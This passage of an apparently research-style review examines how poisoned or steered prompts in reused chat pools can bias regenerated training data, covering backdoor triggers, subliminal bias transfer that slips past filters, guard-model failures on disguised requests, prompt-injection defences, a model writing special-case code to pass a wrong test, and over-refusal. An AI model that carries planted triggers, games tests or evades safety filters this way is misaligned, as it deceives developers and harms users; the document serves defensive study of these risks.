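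Insecure code spread more easily. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended coding tasks contained the planted flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between habits it already has is easier than teaching it something it believes to be false. A political slant may spread more like insecure code, since most models can already argue either side, but the study didn't test that.

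An attacker whose prompts go into a regenerated dataset has no feedback button. Without it, the coin flip achieves much less. For any prompt x, the average gradient over a model's own samples is zero:

E[∇ log P_θ(y | x)] = 0, where y ~ P_θ( · | x).

If the regenerator and the student start as the same model, training on every sampled answer does not, on average, push the student towards the false statement. The upvotes create that push by rewarding only some of the samples. Dubiński and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained models on the models' own answers. They discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", because otherwise the models would have had almost nothing to learn.

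With a different regenerator, the student does move towards the regenerator's answers, including false ones. The attacker would then do better with a prompt that produces the false statement every time than with the coin flip. A developer can also accidentally recreate the effect of the feedback button by having the regenerator write several answers to each prompt and using a scoring model to pick the best. Any bias in the scores towards agreeable answers will then act like an upvote for them.

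### Bias that passes from teacher to student

Steering text can limit the damage only if it appears in the student's training prompts. If the prompts look ordinary but the answers still lean one way, the student can't link the lean to anything unusual in the prompts. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied a case like this. They poisoned a 9-billion-parameter teacher so that it inserted advertisements for a fictitious company into its answers, then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts.

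Twenty-five poisoned examples out of 10,000 made the teacher advertise in 69.4% of its summaries of product reviews, and the student advertised in 76.9%. That difference is within the variation between the three runs, so it is weak evidence that students amplify a bias. In a second version, with 50 poisoned examples spread across many tasks, the student advertised in 33.4% of answers on tasks that neither model had trained on, compared with 5.6% for the teacher. That gap is too large to be due to chance.

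The result shows that a student can extend a bias well beyond the tasks where it learned it, even when the training prompts are benign. It doesn't show that regenerated data will be biased, because a sound regenerator has no planted advertisement. In the second version, the teacher also put advertisements into about 69% of its answers on the student's training tasks, a far higher share than an attacker who controls a small part of a prompt pool could produce.

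A bias can also be limited to one subject or task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. All ten were for a single task, such as writing a poem from a title, and each response included a chosen year, animal, place or name. Of 12 models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, 11 included the planted detail in more than 70% of outputs for that task. On other tasks, the detail appeared in under 0.5% of outputs on average. A pool with one-sided questions about an obscure politician might work similarly, so that only the few users who ask about that politician would see the slant.

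In PoisonForge, training choices mattered more than model size. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning, so results from LoRA may overstate the risk to developers who train all of a model's weights. Calculating the loss on the prompts as well as the responses cut the average from 38.6% to 17.7%. Unlike in regeneration, the attacker in this experiment also wrote the responses and polished them to look natural.

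### Whether the count or the share matters

A few hundred bad answers may affect a model even when they are a small part of a large pool. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which planted a trigger that made the model write gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

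They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, their model chose false financial headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack.

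Other results suggest that the share of poisoned data does matter. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to produce a universal trigger. They also cite work on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts when 0.01% or less of the pre-training data was poisoned. This result may not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisoned documents, because in a corpus of fixed size a lower share also means fewer of them.

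Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether the prompt marks the bad examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, with and without a marker in the system prompt, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to other questions. Before training, the rate was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Marker | Clean examples | Misaligned with marker | Misaligned without marker |
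|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | n/a | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | n/a | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Inoculation prompt | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | Arbitrary tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | At most 3.6% |

When the bad advice had no marker, adding enough clean data made the student about as well behaved as before. With a marker, the same amount of clean data removed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it stayed strong on prompts containing the marker. The share of bad examples in the training data seems to matter more for a general trait, while their number seems to matter more for a triggered one. This interpretation rests on a few experiments on small models, and the preference-data result doesn't fit it well, since that attack used a trigger.

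The marker also worked better when its wording stayed the same. In runs with 6,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, students trained without an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time. Training with one fixed inoculation prompt cut that rate to 11.3% when students were tested without the prompt, but mixing in fifteen paraphrases during training cut it only to 24.2%. At a higher learning rate, the fixed prompt gave no clear protection. So an attacker who rewords each steering prompt to avoid duplicate removal may also make the bad behaviour spread further beyond those prompts.

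In the pool imagined earlier, 900 of the 300,000 responses are bad. If they are unrelated mistakes, that 0.3% share is probably too small to give the student a general trait. But 900 is more than the 250 documents in the pre-training attack and the roughly 500 number lists from which Qwen3-8B began to learn its trigger. The 900 examples could act as one trigger only if their prompts shared a feature and their responses shared a fault. Public logs already contain text that might serve as that shared feature, such as the jailbreak prompt with 3,903 copies in WildChat. A regenerator that complied with a quarter of those attempts would write about 975 harmful answers to prompts with the same wording.

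## How much can filtering the regenerated responses remove?

After the regenerator has answered every prompt, the developer can revise or delete bad answers before training the student. Filters catch many openly harmful answers, but fewer when the prompt was adversarial. They are less reliable on false or one-sided answers. In some experiments, students picked up a trait from answers that had passed every filter.

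### What each filter can detect

A safety classifier, or guard model, is trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A model judge is a general-purpose model that grades answers against a written rubric, so it can check for any fault the developer can describe. Fact and premise checks test individual claims, sometimes with web search. Dataset-level tests examine many answers together, for example by looking for unusually frequent words or averaging the stance of all answers on one topic.

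| Filter | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Harmful content in a single answer | False claims, slant, needless refusals |
| Model judge with a rubric | Any fault the rubric describes, including sycophancy and needless refusals | Subtle harm, bad specialist advice |
| Fact or premise check | False statements | True statements chosen to favour one side |
| Dataset-level test | Repeated wording, one-sided coverage, average slant | Rare faults with nothing in common |

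Fact checks can also remove sound answers. The premise check that Wang and colleagues tested on cancer questions would delete many of them if it were used as a filter.

### Accuracy on adversarial inputs

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and answers. The researchers disguised 538 risky requests in 21 ways, including role-play, translation, codes and scrambled text. Four large open-weight models answered the requests. Other models then labelled the answers, and experts checked a sample of the labels. The table gives the classifiers' results on about 35,000 answers to the disguised requests. Qwen3Guard has two rows because it can also report that it is unsure.

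| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, unsure counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, unsure counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Some disguises worked against all seven classifiers. When the first letters of successive lines spelled out a harmful message, each one missed at least 73% of the unsafe answers.

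In the invented pool from earlier, 3,000 steering prompts produce 900 bad answers and 2,100 good ones. If YuFeng-XGuard performed as it did in this test, it would remove about 570 of the bad answers and leave about 330. It would also delete about 260 good answers, many of them probably refusals that the student needs in its training data. The remaining 330 bad answers would still outnumber the 250 documents in the triggered attack by Souly and colleagues.

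Some developers would rather generate a new answer than lose the prompt. If they keep trying until an answer passes the filter, the bad share of the accepted answers is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the chance that an answer is bad, r is the share of bad answers the filter catches and f is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. With p = 0.3 and YuFeng-XGuard's figures, the result is about 15%. Simply deleting flagged answers gives the same share, but retrying fills all 3,000 places and so leaves about 450 bad answers instead of 330. The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to get a bad answer. In practice, retrying would do more harm on prompts whose bad answers the filter rarely catches.

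The same classifiers can score much higher on another test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and final answers of four small models. On final answers, YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 score of 86.1% and PolyGuard 84.2%, compared with 59.7% and 20.8% in the test by Yang and colleagues. (F1 combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of flagged answers that are unsafe.) The mix of answers probably explains part of the gap. In TRACE, 45% of the final answers were unsafe, and two of the four models had been edited to stop refusing, so their harmful answers may have been blunter. Language doesn't explain the gap, because both classifiers did slightly better in Chinese than in English on TRACE.

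Most of the guard models were worse at judging reasoning than final answers. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 69.9% on answers to 59.6% on reasoning, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 62.9% to 50.7%. A developer training a reasoning model has to filter both, because a model can work through a harmful method in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Guard models were also poor at quoting the passage that justified their verdict, so a developer can't rely on them to mark what needs revising.

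Published accuracy figures may also be too high because a classifier has seen similar prompts in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public test prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Young tested prompts rather than responses, but a developer who chooses a classifier from a public leaderboard to screen responses has the same reason to doubt its published accuracy.

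Model judges have their own weaknesses. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges recognise refusals well but overrate the harm in an answer that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also often disagreed about the same text.

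*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four automated judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. JailJudge, for example, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 (chance is 0.5) on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

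A regenerated dataset would be easier to judge than the answers the human labellers saw. Another automated judge had already flagged all of those answers as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that judges handle well. The result therefore applies best to the second round of checking, when a developer asks a panel of judges to decide which flagged answers are actually harmful.

### Comparing an answer with a plain version of the request

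A steering prompt that misled the regenerator can also mislead a judge that reads it. For example, if the prompt attributes a false claim to a respected source, the judge may accept the claim too. A better check, which follows directly from the definition of a steering prompt, is to write a plain version of the request, have the regenerator answer that as well, and ask the judge which answer serves the plain request better.

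The results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the plain answer would usually be a good baseline for judging harmful content. Their four models gave unsafe answers to between 0.9% and 3.4% of the plain requests, compared with 11.7% to 30.1% of the disguised ones. The classifiers were also more reliable on plain requests. Their disagreement with the reference labels was higher for disguised requests in 45 of the 49 combinations of classifier and risk category. The disguised set contained more unsafe answers and a different mix of questions, so the disguise may not account for the whole increase. Yang and colleagues didn't test using the plain answer as a baseline.

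One of their examples shows how a task can mislead a classifier. A user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the model translates it faithfully. The reference label is "unsafe" because the answer repeats the message without a correction, but YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe. Many developers would agree with YuFeng-XGuard, since the user asked for an accurate translation. The plain version doesn't resolve this disagreement, so the rubric needs a rule for translations and summaries of bad material.

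Comparing answers to loaded and neutral questions can also catch faults that safety classifiers don't check for. If the answer to the loaded question puts the Sphinx on the east bank of the Nile and the answer to the neutral one puts it on the west, at least one is wrong. The judge can detect the contradiction without knowing where the Sphinx is, but it needs a source to decide between the answers. As with mirrored prompts, a developer should compare several answers to each question.

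The method has no effect when the regenerator also gets the plain version wrong, either because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it rarely refuses anything. It also misses one-sided coverage, because a fair question about the costs of a policy is already plain.

### Revising instead of deleting

Rewriting a bad answer can make the student safer than deleting the pair, which is the usual response. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) studied this in *GR-SAP* while trying to preserve models' safety training during later fine-tuning. They had each model write risky questions and answer them, then used a guard model to find the unsafe answers. One version of the dataset left those answers out, and another replaced them with safe ones. They mixed the result into training data for mathematics, medicine and other tasks, making it 10% of the examples.

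The table gives the share of harmful answers on four safety test sets after training, averaged over five tasks.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unsafe answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers deleted | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Deleting unsafe examples barely helped Llama 3, while revising their answers removed most of the problem. The choice made almost no difference for OLMo 2, which gave few harmful answers to begin with. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain from revision to the difficulty of the revised examples. Revision trains the model on the prompts it failed to refuse, whereas deletion leaves that weakness in place.

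Part of the gain may come from how the data was sampled. Unsafe answers were usually under 10% of the synthetic data, but Fang and colleagues drew equal numbers of revised and ordinary examples where they had enough. Their dataset therefore contained far more hard cases than a developer would get by correcting a typical one. More safety data also wasn't always better. When they raised its share from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one set of adversarial prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training.

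The same model wrote the prompts and the answers and was also the student. With an untrusted pool, the regenerator and the student may fail on different prompts, so the revised answers may be less well targeted to the student's weaknesses. The test also counted only harmful answers, so it wouldn't show whether the students had begun to refuse ordinary questions. Even so, when a jailbreak-like prompt gets a harmful answer, replacing that answer with a good refusal is more useful for training than dropping the example.

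### Phantom Transfer

Revision and deletion both depend on finding the bad answers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset in which almost no individual answer looks bad. The earlier experiments showed subliminal learning with lists of numbers, and this attack adapts it to an ordinary instruction dataset.

Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model, either Gemma 3 12B or GPT-4.1, a hidden system prompt telling it to love one target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, each with an added request to be concise. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini, which was told about the attack, then rated each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards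 the target. The researchers discarded any answer with a rating above zero.

The remaining responses looked like short, correct answers. In the United Kingdom dataset, for example, one converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit and another defines an API as "a software intermediary". Draganov and colleagues trained several student models on each dataset and asked them 50 versions of a question about their favourite religion, leader or country, depending on the target. Students trained on clean concise answers almost never named the target, while those trained on the poisoned answers often did. The trait also passed between model families, which usually doesn't happen in subliminal learning. After training on 20,000 examples from Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers, though the figure for Catholicism was only 12%.

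The main comparison tested word-frequency filters and model judges. Each had a basic version, which was given no information about the attack, and an "oracle" version, which was given information a real developer wouldn't have. The oracle judge, for example, was told the target, the method and the teacher. None of the filters caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned samples. The basic judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

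The filters caught every sample in a standard attack that inserts an odd trigger word, and the oracle judge also caught every sample in two subtler attacks from earlier research. The filters failed on Phantom Transfer because the individual answers contained almost nothing they could detect.

Draganov and colleagues also had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often two students named the target after training on data from Gemma 3. The control is the poisoned dataset with a random 10% of samples removed.

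| Student | Target | Control | Oracle judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

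With 50 questions per test, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. Still, paraphrasing lowered the rate in seven of the eight rows, sometimes by more than half, so some of the signal probably lies in the exact wording. But the rate rose in the last row and never reached zero in any row.

Filtering by dataset-level statistics did no better. GPT-4.1 mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers after filtering with each of four methods that look for unusual clusters or outliers among numerical representations of the samples. Draganov and colleagues then trained a classifier on real poisoned samples for all four targets. Filtering with it ended the effect for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

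Poisoned answers had a much larger effect when the prompts were more open-ended. In a test with Catholicism as the target, 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended prompts made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with under 20% for moderately open-ended prompts. A request for a story leaves a model many more choices than an arithmetic question, and each choice can carry a little of the trait. The effect also depended on the share of samples that were poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 samples out of 5,000 had the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. This fits the earlier evidence that the share matters most for a general trait.

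The result also depended on the teacher model, as GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset while Gemma 3 succeeded. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently aligned model may refuse to adopt such a persona regardless of its system prompt. If so, the values of the model regenerating the responses can give some protection that later filters can't.

One version of the attack also hid a signal in the prompts. Gemma 3 reworded the Alpaca prompts while instructed to love Reagan, then answered them while instructed to love Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues removed overt mentions of both and mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. The students favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing removed the effect. Innocent-looking prompts can therefore carry the cue for a trigger, though here the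 attacker also controlled the answers, and half the dataset was poisoned.

### Removing harmful actions and dishonest solutions

A similar effect appears in training data for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of agents at work. Some steps were deliberately harmful, such as lowering another program's priority so that the agent's own task would run faster. Gemini then made a filtered version by removing the harmful steps. For a third dataset, it wrote harmless records from the start.

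Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. Before this training, the model leaked in 4.6% of runs. It leaked in 24.9% after training on the harmful records and 24.6% after training on the filtered ones, so removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. After training on the records written as harmless, it leaked in 15.5%.

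About half of the increase therefore occurred without any harmful instruction. Some of it came from the choice of generator, since harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a rate of 11.0%, compared with 7.3% for a public dataset of tool use. The remaining gap of about nine points between the filtered and the harmless records is the best evidence that something survived the filter. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the tool names and doesn't know whether the signal lies in the words or in the order of the steps.

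The finding is based on one student model and one prompt for the leaking scenario. Neither the untrained model nor any of the trained ones schemed in separate tests, so the damage seems to have been narrow.

In a small coding experiment, the signal was at least partly visible. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, and it wrote such code in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, checked them by hand, and trained the same model on them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

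Readers objected that the result was less surprising because the training data included the model's written reasoning. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. The model may have learned to think about the tests, which led it to cheat. Training on the code alone would have distinguished this explanation from a hidden signal, but the researchers hadn't run that experiment. The result also depended on the student model, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after training on the same solutions.

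Developers train reasoning models on both the reasoning and the final answer, so a filter that checks only the answer will let through reasoning that leans towards the bad behaviour.

### When the steering text stays in the prompt

In these three studies, the instruction that shaped the answers (to love Reagan, to include harmful actions or to pass the tests at any cost) was removed before the student trained on them. In a reused prompt pool, the steering text is usually part of the prompt, so the student trains on it along with the answer. None of the three studies tested that arrangement with prompts from outsiders.

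The coding experiment comes closest, because the researchers also trained the model on honest solutions with the system prompt left in, which reduced cheating. The model learned to solve the problem honestly even when told to cheat, whereas training without the instruction taught it to think about cheating when nobody had mentioned it. This suggests that when steering is overt, a developer who finds a bad answer should correct it and keep the prompt that produced it. Deleting the steering text after generation is riskier because it recreates the conditions of these experiments. A developer who wants to remove that text should do so before generating a new answer.

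Hidden steering is harder for an outsider in a regenerated pool. In Phantom Transfer, one instruction influenced every answer the teacher wrote, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share of the data fell. An outsider's prompt influences only the answer to that prompt, so someone who supplies 1% of the pool would probably fail to plant a general trait this way.

The developer's own system prompt, by contrast, influences every answer and is normally removed before training. Any bias in the regenerator also influences every answer. NVIDIA filtered nationalistic phrases out of its teachers' answers. Phantom Transfer began with much the same step, and its students still learned the trait. A phrase filter removes overt statements, but if the bias also affects the teacher's other answers, the developer may have to change the teacher.

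## What should be done to the prompts, and to the regenerator, before generation?

A developer can prevent some bad answers by screening the prompts and by choosing and instructing the regenerator carefully. However, every screening step also removes or alters some harmless prompts.

### Capping sources and removing duplicates

The first step is to record where each prompt came from, including the dataset, the date and the account or internet address. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often collect instruction data from crowd workers and open-source communities, and that attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting it. These records let the developer cap how many prompts any one source supplies, although a prompt's origin rarely shows whether the prompt is sound.

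With a cap of m prompts per source, an attacker who controls k sources can contribute at most k·m prompts. In the invented pool of 300,000 prompts, three in ten of the attacker's prompts work, so 250 bad answers would take about 833 prompts. With a cap of 50, the attacker would need 17 identities. That is a modest obstacle in a log like WildChat, which required no account. A cap also does little against attacks that need few prompts, such as the one in Rapid Poison, where 18 poisoned submissions out of about 900 were enough.

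The useful data lost to a cap comes from heavy users and from shared addresses, such as a university's. WildChat averages about five conversations per address, so a cap of 50 would probably not affect most addresses.

The developer removes near-duplicates by comparing prompts by their shared word sequences or by numerical representations of their meaning, then keeping one prompt from each group of close matches. This works well on copied jailbreaks. The most common one in WildChat came from 211 users, so a cap of five prompts per user could still leave 1,055 copies, while duplicate removal could leave one. The developer should compare parts of prompts as well as whole prompts, because people paste the same jailbreak text around different requests.

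A loose similarity threshold would also merge questions that differ in one important word, such as questions about the safe dose of a drug for an adult and for a child. A strict threshold would miss reworded false premises. The developer is more likely to find those by counting the claims and topics in the pool.

### Detecting injections and harmful intent

Huang and colleagues tested two defences against Rapid Poison. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inspected each submitted jailbreak for injections before it reached the generator. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean submissions and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. The miss rate rose to 18.5% when the attack targeted multiple-choice questions and to 24.1% when it targeted coding tasks.

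The defence also tried to remove the injections it found. It deleted the entire text in 35% of those cases and left traces of the injection's structure in 56%. These outcomes can't overlap, so at most 9% of the submissions came out clean and usable. Dropping a flagged prompt, or writing a new one on the same subject, therefore looks safer than trying to cut the injection out.

When injections are rare, even a detector with a low rate of false flags can flag more harmless prompts than injections. If the same rates held in a pool of 300,000 prompts with 3,000 injections, the detector would catch about 2,690 injections and flag about 11,290 harmless prompts, so four in five flags would be false. The clean submissions in the test were themselves jailbreaks, so ordinary questions might raise fewer false alarms. But a chat pool contains many legitimate prompts that look like injections, including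 elaborate role-play set-ups and questions about prompt injection.

A classifier for harmful intent also flags some harmless prompts. After training without poison, the Llama Guard 4 classifier in Rapid Poison flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of them, depending on the test set. At those rates, it would wrongly flag roughly 2,400 to 9,500 of 297,000 harmless prompts. The classifier had trained on harmless WildChat queries, so one without that training might do worse.

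Those mistakes matter less if the developer uses the classifier to sort prompts instead of deleting them. Flagged prompts can go to the regenerator with stricter instructions, much as NVIDIA put unsafe prompts into its own templates. A wrongly flagged question then gets a more cautious answer than it needed but stays in the dataset. If that answer is a refusal, though, the student learns to refuse a harmless question.

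### Checking premises and rewriting loaded wording

A premise check can find questions with false premises, such as why the Egyptians built the Sphinx on the east bank of the Nile. Deleting every question that fails would be wasteful, because the checkers that Wang and colleagues tested also rejected many true premises. It is safer to turn a doubtful premise into a question, so that the person still gets an answer if the checker was wrong. The regenerator would then receive "Which bank of the Nile is the Sphinx on, and why did the Egyptians build it there?"

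The same kind of rewriting can remove a stated opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose as the user's wording went from a question to a statement to a conviction. *SWAY* (2026) describes controlled experiments, possibly the same ones, in which models were substantially more sycophantic when the user didn't phrase the input as a question, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. Changing "I'm convinced that rent control ruins cities" to "How does rent control affect cities?" should therefore reduce sycophancy.

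Rewriting prompts neutrally has less obvious drawbacks. It can change the request, for example by turning a request for a persuasive essay into one for an overview. The model that does the rewriting can also influence the prompts, so it needs the same vetting as the regenerator. In one version of Phantom Transfer, prompts that a biased model had reworded carried the cue for a trigger. Finally, training a student only on neutral questions leaves out the loaded ones that real users ask.

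The developer can avoid that last drawback by having the regenerator answer the neutral version, then pairing the answer with the original prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method. They had a model answer a clean prompt, then trained the same model to give that answer when the prompt also contained a user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak. After training, Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its score on a general knowledge test didn't fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9% of one set of jailbreaks, down from 67.8%, but it also answered only 73.1% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, down from 98.1%.

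The answers in a regenerated dataset usually come from a different model than the one being trained. In the study's nearest comparison, a model trained on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with 11.2% of the jailbreaks and answered 87.5% of the harmless prompts that resembled them, so the method can work across models. But the choice of model matters. In the sycophancy test, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its general knowledge score from 90.3% to 66.4%.

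Irpan and colleagues started with clean prompts and added the steering text themselves. A developer using a public pool has only the finished prompts and must work out the plain request inside each one. Irpan and colleagues call this impractical for arbitrary harmful prompts, but it is probably easier when the prompt is a question with one sentence of opinion attached.

### Choosing a regenerator that resists injection

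In the second defence test on Rapid Poison, Huang and colleagues replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign 70B, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. This cut false flags on professional-law questions from 98% to 0%. The attack used fixed, handwritten injections, and the researchers warn that an attacker who adapts to the defence could do much better.

Later work supports the warning. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with the Meta SecAlign method and with a new method of its own, then attacked both versions with PISmith, which trains a separate attacker model against each defended model and gets ten attempts at each example. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that gives one score to a whole answer.

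| Training | Fixed attacks | PISmith | Fixed attacks on tool use | Average usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta SecAlign method | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

The Meta SecAlign method gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. This shows that a 0% attack success rate with fixed attacks doesn't guarantee protection against adaptive ones, though it isn't a direct test of the 70-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues used.

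SecOPD gives feedback on each token of an answer. The model being trained reads a task with an injection in it and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model then rates the same answer as if the injection had never been there. For the token z_t, the feedback is

A_t = log P_original(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log P_trained(z_t | attacked input, z_<t),

where z_<t stands for the tokens before it. A token that makes sense only because of the injection is unlikely given the clean input, so its feedback is negative and training suppresses it. If an answer does the real task and then obeys the injection, training can discourage only the second part.

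Average usefulness didn't change, but the SecOPD version failed on some problems that the original model had solved. Peng and colleagues examined 46 such maths problems. In 20 of them, the SecOPD version had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in 10 it had stopped early. A developer generating data in bulk would need to check for such answers before training on them.

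SecOPD has a more basic limitation for this purpose. It doesn't cover jailbreaks or malicious users, and it needs trusted instructions and untrusted text in separately marked messages. In a prompt pool, the untrusted text is the user's message, which also contains the instructions the regenerator should follow.

In one of the paper's examples, the trusted instruction asked for an explanation of terms, and the untrusted text contained a question about biodiversity and an order to add a sentence about winter. The SecOPD model answered the question and ignored the order. Putting whole user prompts in the untrusted message would create a similar setup, so the model might also ignore a genuine request to answer in two sentences.

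The method fits better when a user has pasted in an article or email. The developer can put the user's request in the trusted message and the pasted material in the untrusted one. But a person or model has to find the boundary between the two. An attacker can also still put a harmful instruction in the part that looks like the request.

### Instructions for the regenerator

The developer can use the system prompt to tell the regenerator to correct false premises, treat pasted text as material to work on rather than instructions, and refuse when it should. The system prompt shouldn't forbid comments, since that can suppress corrections.

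Instructions against sycophancy can make a model too stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested system prompts that told models not to defer to the user. The models also became less willing to adopt the position of a source in the prompt, although the instructions hadn't mentioned sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones. A regenerator with such instructions might ignore a sound article that describes something newer than its training data. A developer should test a system prompt on prompts with true claims as well as prompts with false ones before using it on the whole pool.

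Instructions about refusals should cover their wording. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that," and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% and 41% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in two tests after training on refusals with both parts, and 71% and 60% after training on the reasons alone.

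Safety changed little. Average compliance across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts was 21% with both parts and 20% with reasons only. On one set of plain harmful requests, however, compliance rose from 2% to 6%. Reasons that named the specific act worked better than vague ones about "this type of request." The model answered 80% and 72% of the harmless questions with specific reasons, but only 66% and 60% with vague ones.

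Kim and Kim suggest that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to surface features of a prompt. A regenerator instructed to explain the specific danger, without apologising first, should therefore write more useful refusals. Evol-Instruct's rule for deleting short responses that contain "sorry" would also not remove these refusals. But a filter that detects refusals by stock phrases could misclassify them as compliance.

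### Cleaning first and generating afterwards

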